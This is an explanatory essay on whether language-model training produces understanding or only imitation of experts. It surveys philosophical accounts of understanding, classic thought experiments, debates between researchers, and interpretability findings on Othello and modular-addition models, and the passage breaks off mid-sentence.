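# Do pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and human feedback give language models understanding, or only the ability to imitate experts?

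## What the claim says and what would count as understanding

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. Its behavior depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers give the network a training task, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the network does the task well. No one writes down the steps by which the model answers a question about contract law or the strength of a bridge, so its developers do not know in advance what it will learn, and often cannot say afterward what it has learned.

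One common answer is that a language model only learns to sound like people who know things. On this view, a model's explanation of why a bridge stays up reads like an engineer's because training rewarded the resemblance, and the model has no grasp of loads or forces. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, lists "glorified autocomplete" and "stochastic parrots" among the slogans for this view, and notes that several of them began as narrower arguments and later became general verdicts. The version worth examining is based on the details of training. On that version, training produces only *imitation*, meaning that the model says what an expert would say because those words resemble what experts have said, without grasping what makes them right.

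### The training stages

In pre-training, the first stage, developers gather a very large body of text, and a program cuts it into *tokens*, each usually a word or part of a word. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common program that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then shifts the weights slightly so that the token that did come next would have received a higher probability. After trillions of tokens, the developers have a *base model*, which continues text. If someone types in a question, it may answer, or it may add four more questions, because a question in an exam paper is often followed by others.

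*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) teaches the model to answer requests. Developers collect example requests with good answers, some written by subject experts, and train the model to predict those answers token by token. This is the same task as in pre-training, on different text. "Imitation" is close to a literal description of SFT, since the model is scored on how well it matches an answer someone else has already given.

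*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains the model on people's preferences rather than on examples to copy. The model writes several answers to the same request, and human raters mark the ones they prefer. Developers use these judgments to train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict which of two answers people would prefer and give each a score. The language model then writes many new answers, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. As Lin points out, SFT and RLHF both change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, although people often think they leave the model's core unchanged.

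These three stages were the standard recipe when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Since late 2024, beginning with OpenAI's o1, leading models have gone through a further stage, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. It usually writes out long intermediate reasoning before answering. Answers that pass the check earn a reward, whether or not they resemble an expert's answer or would appeal to a reader. Researchers call everything after pre-training *post-training*.

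### The argument and its missing premise

Keller and Eisenmann trace much of the skepticism about language models to the simplicity of the training task. They cite the ethicist David Leslie, who concluded in 2023 that models "stitch together vectorized symbol strings based on the probabilities of their co-occurrence". Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, call this the deflationary view. It treats a language model as a huge descendant of n-gram models, which counted how often one word followed a particular sequence of others, such as how often "dog" rather than "cat" came after "The best pet is a". The argument can be extended to all three stages of training.

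1. Pre-training and SFT reward a model for matching what people, including experts, have written.
2. RLHF rewards a model for answers that people approve of.
3. A model can earn these rewards without grasping why an answer is right.
4. Training gives a model only what its rewards require.
5. Therefore the trained model imitates experts and does not understand what it says.

The claims about what each stage rewards are broadly accurate, though the one about pre-training is too narrow, because the target is whatever the author wrote, expert or not. The claims do not cover reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Extending the conclusion to current models therefore requires a separate argument that a model can also reach checkable answers without understanding, for instance through memorized tricks.

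The main problem is the premise that training gives a model only what its rewards require. The argument depends on this premise, but people who make the argument seldom state it. Keller and Eisenmann answer it with a comparison to evolution. Natural selection favors only survival and reproduction, but animals evolved to defend territory and form social bonds because doing so helped them survive and reproduce. Similarly, a network trained to predict text about chemistry might come to represent some chemistry because doing so improves its predictions. Beckmann and Queloz make the related point that we can learn little about *how* a model performs its training task from knowing what the task is.

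This reply shows only that a simple reward can produce complex inner workings, not that next-token prediction has done so. Shortcuts can also earn the reward, and when a shortcut scores as well as real understanding, the reward doesn't favor understanding. So the training task alone can't settle whether language models understand.

The claim that this training produces only imitation has two versions. The *in-principle* version is that no training of this kind could yield understanding, however large the model and however good its answers. Examples include Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's story of an octopus that learns language by listening in on an undersea cable, and the objection by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, that a model of what people say is not a model of what happens in the world. The *empirical* version is that the training of existing models did in fact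 produce only imitation.

Different evidence bears on each version. Someone who holds the in-principle version needs to name an ingredient that the training leaves out and explain why nothing else can stand in for it. High test scores should not change their mind, but a single clear case of understanding that arose from such training would refute the claim. The empirical version may hold for one model but not its successor, or for a model's legal advice but not its arithmetic. Keller and Eisenmann warn against a common mistake, inferring from a model's failure on one kind of puzzle that it lacks the corresponding ability altogether. The inference works only if understanding is all or nothing, and among humans it plainly comes in degrees.

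### Senses of understanding

Whether the conclusion is true also depends on what "understanding" means. Most philosophers start from the idea that understanding something means seeing how its parts fit together, but their accounts differ from there. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) sort these accounts by asking which of two imaginary programs understands falling objects better. Both programs predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of past measurements. EQUATION computes the distance from Newton's laws, using *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time. On a test drawn from cases in the table, LOOK-UP gets 83% right, while EQUATION gets only 76% because its formula ignores air resistance.

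On a *model-based* account the answer is EQUATION, because it internally represents how distance depends on time and the table does not. On an *ability-based* account understanding consists in performance, and LOOK-UP does better on this one test. But if the tester asks about a time missing from the table, such as a fall of 3.7 seconds, the formula gives about 67 meters and LOOK-UP gives no answer. An ability-based account can therefore favor EQUATION too, provided that the relevant ability includes handling new cases.

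Beckmann and Queloz offer the most detailed model-based account of understanding in language models. They treat understanding as grasping connections and distinguish three kinds, each building on the one before.

- *Conceptual understanding* connects the many appearances of one thing. A system that has it treats "the orange bridge in San Francisco", the name "Golden Gate Bridge" and the same name in Japanese as pointing to a single object.
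- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts to one another as the facts connect them. The system links Marie Curie to physics because it holds a representation of that fact, and the sentence is more to it than a likely string of words. In its more demanding form, the system also keeps its representation up to date as the situation changes.
- *Principled understanding* connects many facts through the rule that generates them. A child who has memorized the multiplication table has the facts, and a child who can multiply any two numbers has the principle.

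Beckmann and Queloz argue that language models achieve all three in at least some cases, citing structures that researchers have found inside trained networks. They also distinguish two kinds of understanding. A model may have *crystallized* understanding of a principle, which it acquired in training and can now apply, but lack the *fluid* kind, which would let it discover a new principle when it meets an unfamiliar problem. Critics who point to models' trouble with unfamiliar puzzles have good reason to doubt their fluid understanding, but this trouble does not show that models lack the crystallized kind.

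Freeborn's *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) sets out a similar standard. A system understands a property of a target if it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, if stable principles connect that model to the target, and if the model supports reliable prediction. Freeborn thinks that present systems often meet this standard but fall short of scientific understanding. Their internal terms do not match the target's, they do not explicitly explain the target through something more basic, and they connect facts about it only weakly. Freeborn calls this the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis. If it is right, a system could have real but patchy understanding, so "imitation or understanding?" is too coarse a question.

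On ability-based accounts, understanding is the ability to use what one has learned and transfer it to new cases. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein held that to understand a word is to be able to use it properly, whatever goes on in the head. James Woodward, a philosopher of science, ties understanding to being able to answer the question "what if things had been different?" Lin's idea of functional understanding is similar, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks. Lin thinks current models have a good deal of it in bounded areas.

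Most computer scientists work with some version of this idea whenever they give a model a standard test. But test scores are more reliable evidence about people than about models. Chen and colleagues use the example of the American bar exam, on which GPT-4 could score in the top 10%. Examiners trust a law student's high score because people who score well can usually handle new cases and have some experience of legal work. Nobody has shown that the same is true of language models. Chen and colleagues also note that any measure becomes poorer evidence once developers optimize a system for it, which matters when the training itself optimizes for human approval.

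Some philosophers add a condition about history, usually called *grounding*. Suppose an image classifier sorts a photograph into "class 949". That label is connected to strawberries only because the training photographs in that class showed strawberries and human labelers meant strawberries by it. A language model that has read about strawberries is connected to them only indirectly, through the people who wrote the text. Some think this is enough, since most of us refer to Napoleon in a similarly indirect way. Others require contact through senses and action, or an intention to communicate, and say that language models have neither.

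A further condition is *experience*. A mother might tell her thirteen-year-old daughter that she does not yet know what love is, even though the girl knows what the word means. On this view, people can understand some things only by having felt them, and a model trained on text could at best describe them correctly.

Most of the dispute about imitation can proceed without settling whether language models are conscious, because the claim that models copy experts without grasping why the experts are right is about structure and use. EQUATION and LOOK-UP differ in their structure and in how they handle new cases, and neither difference involves feeling. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding ever requires consciousness. Some think that imagining a scene, such as the Sun and the Earth drawn to scale, gives a deeper understanding than the ratio alone can. Even if so, experience may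 be just one way of acquiring the inner representation that provides the understanding, as Chen and colleagues suggest.

### What behavior alone can settle

Two thought experiments aim to show that a system can give good answers without understanding. John Searle published the first, the Chinese Room, in 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room and receives messages in Chinese. The person follows a book of instructions for matching characters to characters and passes out replies that a Chinese speaker would find sensible. Searle argues that the person understands none of the messages or replies. He concludes that a computer running a program doesn't understand either, however convincing its replies, because it too only follows instructions for handling symbols.

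The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the person is only one part of a system, roughly as a processor is one part of a computer. On this view, if anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of person, book and notes. Searle answered that the person could memorize the book, so that the whole system was inside them, and still not understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of the reply were not persuaded, because they held that the memorized program would still be a system distinct from the person's own knowledge.

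Searle's Chinese room does show that a system can give correct replies even though the part that carries out the steps understands nothing. It is less helpful with the argument from training, because it doesn't depend on how the instruction book was produced. If Searle's argument succeeds, it succeeds against every computer program, including one never trained to imitate anyone. It also leaves mostly open what the book would have to contain, which is the main question for a model-based account.

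The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says. It describes an imaginary machine whose workings are fully known. A large team of programmers lists every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's contributions make sense, perhaps by working out how Block's Aunt Bertha would respond. A simple machine stores the list. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the next line. It repeats the search with each new sentence from the judge until the hour ends. Its replies are always sensible, but in Block's judgment it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Later philosophers named it Blockhead.

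Block concludes only that a machine answering from the list echoes someone else's intelligence. If it comes out with a clever pun, some programmer thought of that pun for that conversation. Similarly, a person can hold their own against two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. Block allows that Martians whose inner workings are quite different from ours could be fully intelligent, and that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own.

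The obvious reply to Block is that his machine could not exist, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>80</sup> possible strings of twenty words, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. This does not save the definition that Block attacked, since an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a definition. But it does show that a real system that copes with a wide range of conversations nobody foresaw cannot be using a complete list, and must have some more compact way of producing its answers. *Behaviorism and psychologism* gives a different reply, that the machine's linguistic behavior, and not its inner processing, accounts for its lack of intelligence. If that is right, Block's machine gives no reason to consider a system's inner processing. Block had considered one apparent gap in the machine's behavior, its silence about recent news, and answered that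 an intelligent castaway would not know the news either.

On the deflationary view, as Beckmann and Queloz describe it, language models are real-world approximations of Blockhead, an imaginary machine that looks up a stored reply to every prompt. This cannot be literally true, because although models sometimes recite passages from their training text, they hold far too little to have stored a reply for every prompt. But they could still fall short of an expert's understanding by relying on rough rules of thumb that work on most questions. Familiar questions can't distinguish such rules from a grasp of principle, so we need to test models on unfamiliar questions or examine their inner workings.

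### Talking like an expert and working as one

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise, and their distinction fits the "sounding like an expert" charge more closely than either thought experiment. *Interactional expertise* is fluency in the language of a specialist field, which a person acquires by talking with its practitioners over a long time. *Contributory expertise* is the ability to do the field's work and advance it. Most practitioners have both, but a good science journalist or a sociologist of science may have a lot of interactional expertise and no contributory expertise.

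Collins tested the idea on himself. He had spent decades among the physicists who try to detect gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that violent cosmic events produce, but he had never done such physics. In an experiment that *Nature* reported in 2006, he and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered seven questions about the field. Nine researchers from the field then compared the two sets of answers without knowing who had written which. Seven could not tell which set was the physicist's, and the other two picked Collins's.

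This result shows that expert judges reading written answers can fail to notice that the author has never done the work, and a chatbot conversation is the same kind of test. Impressive talk about physics is therefore weak evidence that a model could do physics. But Collins had to work out what the physicists' ideas implied for the questions he was asked, and he had learned to do so mainly through language. By the standard of use, he understood a good deal about gravitational waves. If a language model had only interactional expertise, it would be unfair to call that "mere imitation", although Collins himself has long been skeptical of machine intelligence and would not readily grant that a machine has this expertise.

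The test for contributory expertise is harder, because a model would have to produce something new to specialists that holds up when they check it. Passing would show that a model can do more than repeat what experts have said. It would not quite prove understanding, because a brute-force search can find a new prime number without understanding what primes are.

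## Pre-training: what predicting text can and cannot teach

Pre-training adjusts a network's weights to lower the *cross-entropy loss*. At each position in the training text, the network gives some probability *q* to the token that comes next, and the penalty is −ln *q*. The penalty is about 0.1 when *q* is 0.9, 0.7 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. The loss is the average penalty over all positions.

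The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the proportions in which people write things, true or false. Suppose that 70% of the documents containing "7 × 8 =" continue with 56 and 30% with 54. If *q* is the network's probability for each continuation, the average loss is −0.7 ln *q*(56) − 0.3 ln *q*(54). This reaches its minimum of 0.61 when the network gives 56 a probability of 0.7 and 54 a probability of 0.3. A network that gives 0.99 to the correct answer and 0.01 to the wrong one has a loss of 1.39. In general, if *p* is the distribution of human text, the expected loss is the entropy of *p* plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of *q* from *p*. The entropy is fixed and reflects how unpredictable people's writing is. The KL divergence measures the mismatch between the two distributions and is zero only when they are identical.

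A perfect base model would therefore reproduce human errors, but only in the contexts where people make them. If most of the 54s come from pupils' homework, a network can lower its loss further by predicting 56 in textbooks and giving 54 some probability in homework. Representing both the right answer and the ways pupils miss it probably helps the network predict their mistakes. So training on mistakes can give a network the information it would need to avoid them.

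### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020) make the best-known argument that text prediction cannot produce understanding in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They define *form* as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, sounds or bytes. They define *meaning* as the relation between a form and something outside language, above all what the speaker intends to communicate. In their account, to understand an expression is to recover that intent. They conclude that a system trained only on form has "a priori no way to learn ...".

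In their story, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. An octopus, O, taps the undersea cable. He knows no English, but he is very good at finding statistical patterns, and he learns to predict how B will answer A. One day he cuts the cable and answers in B's place. He manages small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. O has never seen a coconut or a rope, so he repeats B's usual reply to similarly worded messages, "Cool idea, great job!" Finally a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and begs for a way to make a weapon. O has nothing useful to offer. When Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, one of its continuations included advice to punch the bear with a stick and then run to the store.

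The story treats two abilities as one. The first is picking out a coconut from a row of objects, which requires senses that text cannot provide. The second is giving advice that works. Advice is itself text, and whether text can teach it depends on how much people have written about the behavior of ropes, sticks and bears. A base model trains on engineering manuals, accident reports and physics courses, whereas O overhears two people chatting. Bender and Koller reply that more text would not help, because people keep having new things to say about a changing world, so O would have to memorize infinitely many messages and replies. This argument assumes that a system without grounded meaning can only memorize, like Block's imaginary machine.

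They give the example of a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, with no record of what any program does when it runs, and then asked to execute a program. They call this request ridiculous because the training data leaves out what the model would need. But they admit that code collections include unit tests, which specify what a piece of code should return for a given input. They say a learner could conceivably work out the meaning of Java from these tests if its developers had equipped it to recognize and interpret them.

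Arithmetic is a similar case. In 2020, Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 to continue "Three plus five equals", and its answers included seven, six, ten and five. They judged the problem to be beyond any model trained purely on text. But GPT-3, which came out the same year and was also trained only to predict text, could add two-digit numbers almost without error after seeing a few examples. This is probably because people write down sums together with their answers, so the text contains both inputs and outputs, as unit tests do.

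Under Bender and Koller's definition of meaning, a system that can add any two numbers still does not understand "three plus five" unless it can recover what a speaker intends by it. Anyone who accepts this version of the grounding condition has reason to accept their conclusion about models trained on text alone. They do not extend that conclusion to training that pairs words with images or other evidence of what the words are about.

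### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton* (September 2025) that a model of the world makes it possible to predict what will happen, whereas language models predict what a person would say. This objection does not depend on a definition of meaning. In reinforcement learning, Sutton's field, a learner acts, observes the consequences and adjusts. Text prediction has no such consequences. The text records what somebody said but does not define the right thing to say, so Sutton sees no ground truth to learn from and no goal to pursue. He adds that a user's reply will not surprise a model, in the sense that an unexpected reply changes nothing in it.

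The point about surprise applies to models after training. Patel pointed out that during pre-training, a network does predict what comes next and is then adjusted based on the actual text. Sutton answered that the next token is an action, something the speaker should say, and not the world's response.

That description fits an essay better than a laboratory notebook. In a notebook, the tokens after "we added the acid and" record what happened next, so a network that predicts notebooks well must predict the outcomes of experiments, at least the recorded ones. The same holds for chess games, repair logs and case histories. But the network cannot choose the experiments or try a move that nobody tried, and if every writer shares a false belief about some outcome, nothing in pre-training will correct it. This objection is narrower than Sutton's, but it is sound. He also makes an exception for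 mathematics, where he thinks that working out the consequences of assumptions is a matter of computation and a system can have the goal of finding a proof, so success in mathematics would not refute him.

Patel's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (October 2025) replies in part that imitation is just reinforcement learning with a very short horizon, in which the network guesses one token and receives a reward based on how much probability it gave to the true one. The comparison is strained, because in reinforcement learning the learner's choice affects what it meets next, while in pre-training the text that follows is the same whatever the network predicted.

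Patel's other point is stronger. Developers have used reinforcement learning to produce models that win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and write working applications, two tasks where the results can be checked. They could not have started with an untrained network, because it would almost never have produced a correct answer to reward. Imitating people gave the models a starting point. Patel compares two Go programs from DeepMind: AlphaGo, which began with human games, and AlphaZero, which used none. AlphaZero played better, but both were superhuman, so starting with human games had not limited AlphaGo to a human level.

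A good starting point does not show that a model understands, since a large stock of plausible moves might serve just as well. Patel thinks it is mostly a semantic question whether to call what pre-training produces a world model or only a model of people. He objects to defining "world model" by the process that is supposed to build one rather than by what the model can do. He concedes to Sutton that language models do not keep learning on the job and that they train on the equivalent of tens of thousands of years of human experience.

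### Modeling what produced the text

Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, took nearly the opposite view when he told Patel in March 2023 that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality." He argued that the statistics of text come from the world and the people who wrote it. A short list of phrases cannot capture those statistics, so to compress them, a network has to represent what generates them, including people's thoughts, feelings and ways of doing things.

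Addition shows how this pressure works. There are a million ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999. A network trained on 10,000 of them could memorize each pair's sum, which would cover 1% of the possible questions. It could instead learn the schoolbook method, which needs only the hundred sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying, and covers all million. Both solutions have zero loss on the 10,000 training pairs. On a new pair, the schoolbook method still has zero loss, but a network that only memorized sums has to guess. If it gives every answer from 0 to 1,998 equal probability, its loss is about 7.6. New text keeps introducing new sums, so pre-training on enough of them favors the schoolbook method.

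A network can get better at predicting sums without learning the schoolbook rule for addition. Knowing that 347 + 285 ends in 2 rules out nine-tenths of the possible answers, and a rough idea of the size rules out most of the others. Each shortcut lowers the loss, and a network may learn several of them instead of the rule. Researchers have found circuits for addition inside trained models that combine partial methods of this kind. The pressure to learn a subject also depends on how often it comes up. If sums are rare in the training text, getting them right hardly changes the average loss, and a network of limited size may lower its loss more by using its capacity for something more common.

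Sutskever's claim therefore depends heavily on the word "well". Perfect prediction of everything people write might well require a model of nearly everything they write about, but no real network comes close to predicting perfectly. Sutskever has since become more guarded. In November 2025, in Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, he described pre-training data as the whole world "as projected by people onto text", but also said that models generalize "dramatically worse than people". He observed that a fifteen-year-old has taken in a tiny fraction of the data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and does not make the models' mistakes. These remarks about what existing models have acquired are compatible with his earlier interview, which was about what very good prediction would require.

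### Equal loss, different behavior

More data can separate the table from the carrying rule because their losses differ on new sums. Other solutions would have the same loss however much training data there was, yet behave differently on inputs the data never includes. For example, a network trained on sums of numbers up to 999 might learn a method that works at any length or one that fails at four digits. Both methods would have the same loss as long as the training text never included sums with four-digit numbers.

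Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) formalize this in *Position*. The expected loss weights each stretch of text by how often it occurs. Prompts that never occur have a weight of zero, so the network's answers to them do not affect the loss. These answers are *non-identifiable*, meaning that even infinite data would not determine them.

Reizinger and colleagues used an artificial language defined by two rules. Each string has equal numbers of *a*s and *b*s, and an *a* never follows a *b*, so *aabb* is valid. They trained a small network to predict such strings and then gave it prompts that already broke the second rule, such as *abaa*. The network still made the numbers match in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 training runs, while an untrained network never did. They then trained two more models, one with extra examples that encouraged matching on these prompts and one with extra examples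 that discouraged it. Both reached the same test loss as the original, but their success rates at matching were very different.

Since the loss did not favour one solution over another, something else must have produced the 43.7%. Reizinger and colleagues attribute it to *inductive bias*, the tendency of a network's design and training procedure to reach some solutions more readily than others that fit the data equally well. Few prompts have zero probability in real text, but the problem remains for rare ones. For a simplified kind of training data, they prove that one model can learn a task from examples in its prompt while another, with a loss arbitrarily close to the first's, gets the task wrong. Sutskever therefore cannot infer from a low loss that a model has found a principle that holds beyond its data.

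In chess, a player whose king is under attack is *in check* and must deal with the attack at once. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained models on the moves of games in which no check occurs, then tested them on the first check in other games. The legal reply that the models ranked highest was the move played in 65–68% of games. For models that had trained on replies to check, the figure was 68–71%.

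A model could rank good moves using general chess sense, so a second test offered the same two moves on a pair of boards, with one move legal only on the first board and the other legal only on the second. A method that ignored the board would never get both right. The largest model trained without checks, with 163 million parameters (weights), preferred the legal move on both boards in 78% of pairs, compared with 93–97% for models that had trained on replies to check. The models trained without checks had evidently learned a good deal from the rest of chess about a situation they had never seen.

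However, they had not learned the principle that the king must not stay under attack. When a knight gave check, a small model from the same experiment put only 57% of its probability on legal moves. When the only legal reply was to block the attack with another piece, it put 39% on legal moves. Marosi and Antal then trained it on 3,072 replies to knight checks, which no piece can block. Its probability on legal moves rose to 90% for knight checks but fell to 35% when it had to block. A person who had learned the principle from the same examples would have improved in both situations. These are tiny models of a single game, but the pattern is close to what Freeborn's Fractured Understanding Hypothesis predicts, which is that models learn real regularities but connect them poorly.

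The missing skill also took little training to add. Marosi and Antal trained other models on games that included checks but left the replies out of the loss. When they put the replies back, the models reached a set level of competence with less than 1% of the tokens that an untrained network needed, or 3.1–7.5% counting a short warm-up. The models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn an arbitrary rule as to learn the real one, although the two were equally hard for an untrained network. Training on the rest of the game had prepared them for the real rule in particular.

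### Can an imitator surpass its teachers?

If the ideal base model matches the distribution of human text, it seems it could at most equal the people who wrote it. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this. Suppose that several experts face the same questions and contribute equally to the training data. The model with the lowest loss is then the average of the experts. If it answers by sampling from its learned probabilities, its expected score is the average of their scores, which cannot be higher than the best expert's score.

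But developers can change this by setting the model's *temperature*, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each token as often as its probability indicates. Near zero, it almost always picks the most likely one. Suppose that 70% of writers get a certain sum right and the other 30% make scattered errors. Sampling at a temperature of 1 gives the right answer 70% of the time, while always choosing the most likely answer gives it every time. Choosing this way works like a vote among the writers, so the right answer can win without a majority if it is more common than any single error. But if 60% of writers make the same error, the most likely answer is wrong every time, and the model does worse than it would by sampling.

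Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They trained three networks of 50 million parameters on games from the website Lichess, as plain text, with no board, no rules and no player ratings. The networks trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. Each then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three strengths, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 played at a rating of around 1500, well above anyone whose games they had trained on. At a temperature of 1, they did not play better than those players. The network capped at 1500 did not outperform the players in its training games at any temperature.

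The gain came from avoiding blunders. In games by the network capped at 1000, low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is roughly a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that the same is not true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player, so a vote has less to correct. Consistent with this, the moves in the 1500 data were less varied. They also warn against overinterpreting the result, which offers no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

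The experiment does refute the simple ceiling argument, and the network does more than count votes. By about the fifteenth move, nearly every game has reached a position that occurs nowhere else in the data, so there are no votes to count. The network has to treat the new position like others in its training data, which requires some representation of what they have in common. Other researchers have found representations of the board inside similar networks.

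Voting still fails when most people share a misconception. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, examined two other ways a model can surpass the people it learns from. They invented a large network of facts about fictional people and places, created simulated experts who each knew some of the facts, and trained language models on what the experts wrote. When the experts' errors were independent, voting let a model answer more than 80% of questions correctly, even though each of the 100 experts had only 20% of the facts right.

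They call the second route *skill selection*. Each expert knew a different part of the network and wrote mostly about that part. With enough experts, a model reached nearly perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. A model can therefore cover more topics than any of the experts without surpassing the best expert on any single topic. Skill selection requires people who know a subject to write about it more than people who don't, which is plausible for cryptography but less so for nutrition.

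*Skill generalization*, the third, comes closest to what Sutskever had in mind, because no expert knows the answer. One expert might know who founded a company and another where that person was born, and the model is asked where the company's founder was born. After training on 80,000 two-step facts, each with both halves known to a single expert, a model with a billion parameters correctly answered 34% of the questions that combined facts from different experts. A shortcut based on which names and relations occur together got 20%. Varying the wording of the single facts raised the model's score to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised its score to over 60%, though Abreu and colleagues note that each step is then known to some expert.

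None of these experiments tests Sutskever's stronger claim. He told Patel that a good enough model, asked what a person with far greater insight than anyone alive would do, might extrapolate the answer from the writing of ordinary people. The experiments show that models can correct, select and, less reliably, combine knowledge from their sources. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework leaves out the discovery of new skills.

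## What has been found inside trained models

Networks with the same training loss can work in different ways, so researchers have to look inside a particular model to find out what it has learned. They can inspect every number in it, which is more detail than they can get from a human expert's brain, but the numbers have no labels to show what they represent.

### Probing and intervention

As a network processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called *activations*. To test whether a layer's activations indicate that a sentence is about a bridge, researchers can run many sentences through the network, record the layer's activations, and train a small separate classifier to tell the bridge sentences from the others. Researchers call this method *probing* and the classifier a *probe*. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results,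 and a high total means "bridge". The weights define a *direction* in the space of possible activations. A direction that corresponds to a recognizable concept is a *feature*.

A successful probe shows that a network's activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. A network computes its activations from the input, so they contain a good deal of information about the input even if the network has learned nothing. Beckmann and Queloz mention a skeptic's comparison with a climate simulation, which may have no variable for the jet stream even though a suitable classifier could still find the jet stream in its numbers.

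Language models produce similar activations for the names of similar colors, so the arrangement of these activations roughly matches the layout of human color space. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns that such matches are easy to find. This one might reflect only how people use color words. Williams argues that a match counts as representation only if the system uses it and that use explains why the system succeeds at its task.

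*Intervention* tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers change the activations while the network is running and check whether the output changes as it should if the activations mean what the probe suggests. For example, Anthropic researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When they fixed the feature's activation at ten times its usual maximum and asked about the model's physical form, the output described the model as the bridge. The feature therefore affects the output, but in a stricter test researchers would predict one particular new answer. They can do this in small artificial worlds, where they know what the right answer would be.

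### The Othello experiments

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. A disc can change color many times, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds which square.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares. The model was not shown the board or told the rules, yet its top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. They then trained another model without any games that open on square C5, which make up a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was only 0.02%, so memorized games cannot explain the result.

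The researchers next probed for the state of each square: black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time. A more complex probe, a small neural network, was wrong only 1.7% of the time. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network, so the complex probe had not simply worked out the board for itself.

The researchers adjusted the network's activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed color. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. If the change had not affected the predictions, there would have been 2.68. On 1,000 boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, the average was 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. The training games could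 not have included these boards, so the predictions cannot have come from a resemblance to earlier positions.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why the linear probes had failed. The network represents discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, so the coding swaps on every turn. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right 99.6% of the time. Adding one of the directions from these probes to the activations changed the predicted moves as effectively as the earlier, more elaborate method.

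But the represented board did not explain everything the network did. From about the middle of the game, the network often had all the legal moves right at a layer before the whole board could be read off. As the board fills up, the remaining empty squares are more likely to all be legal moves, so simpler cues may be enough. Changing the represented board still changed the predicted moves in these late positions. Nanda and colleagues therefore suspect that the network uses more than one method at once.

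The Othello network has a *world model*, an internal representation of how some part of the world is arranged and changes, which the network uses to produce its answers. The world it models is small, with 64 squares and no hidden information. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all of them learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways.

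### From memorizing sums to a general method

The Othello work shows what a network represents, but less about how the network computes with it. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the complete method a small network uses to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. On this clock, 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 is one full turn plus 37. There are 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon got all the training pairs right but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the same data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call *grokking*.

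By then, the network added two numbers *a* and *b* as follows.

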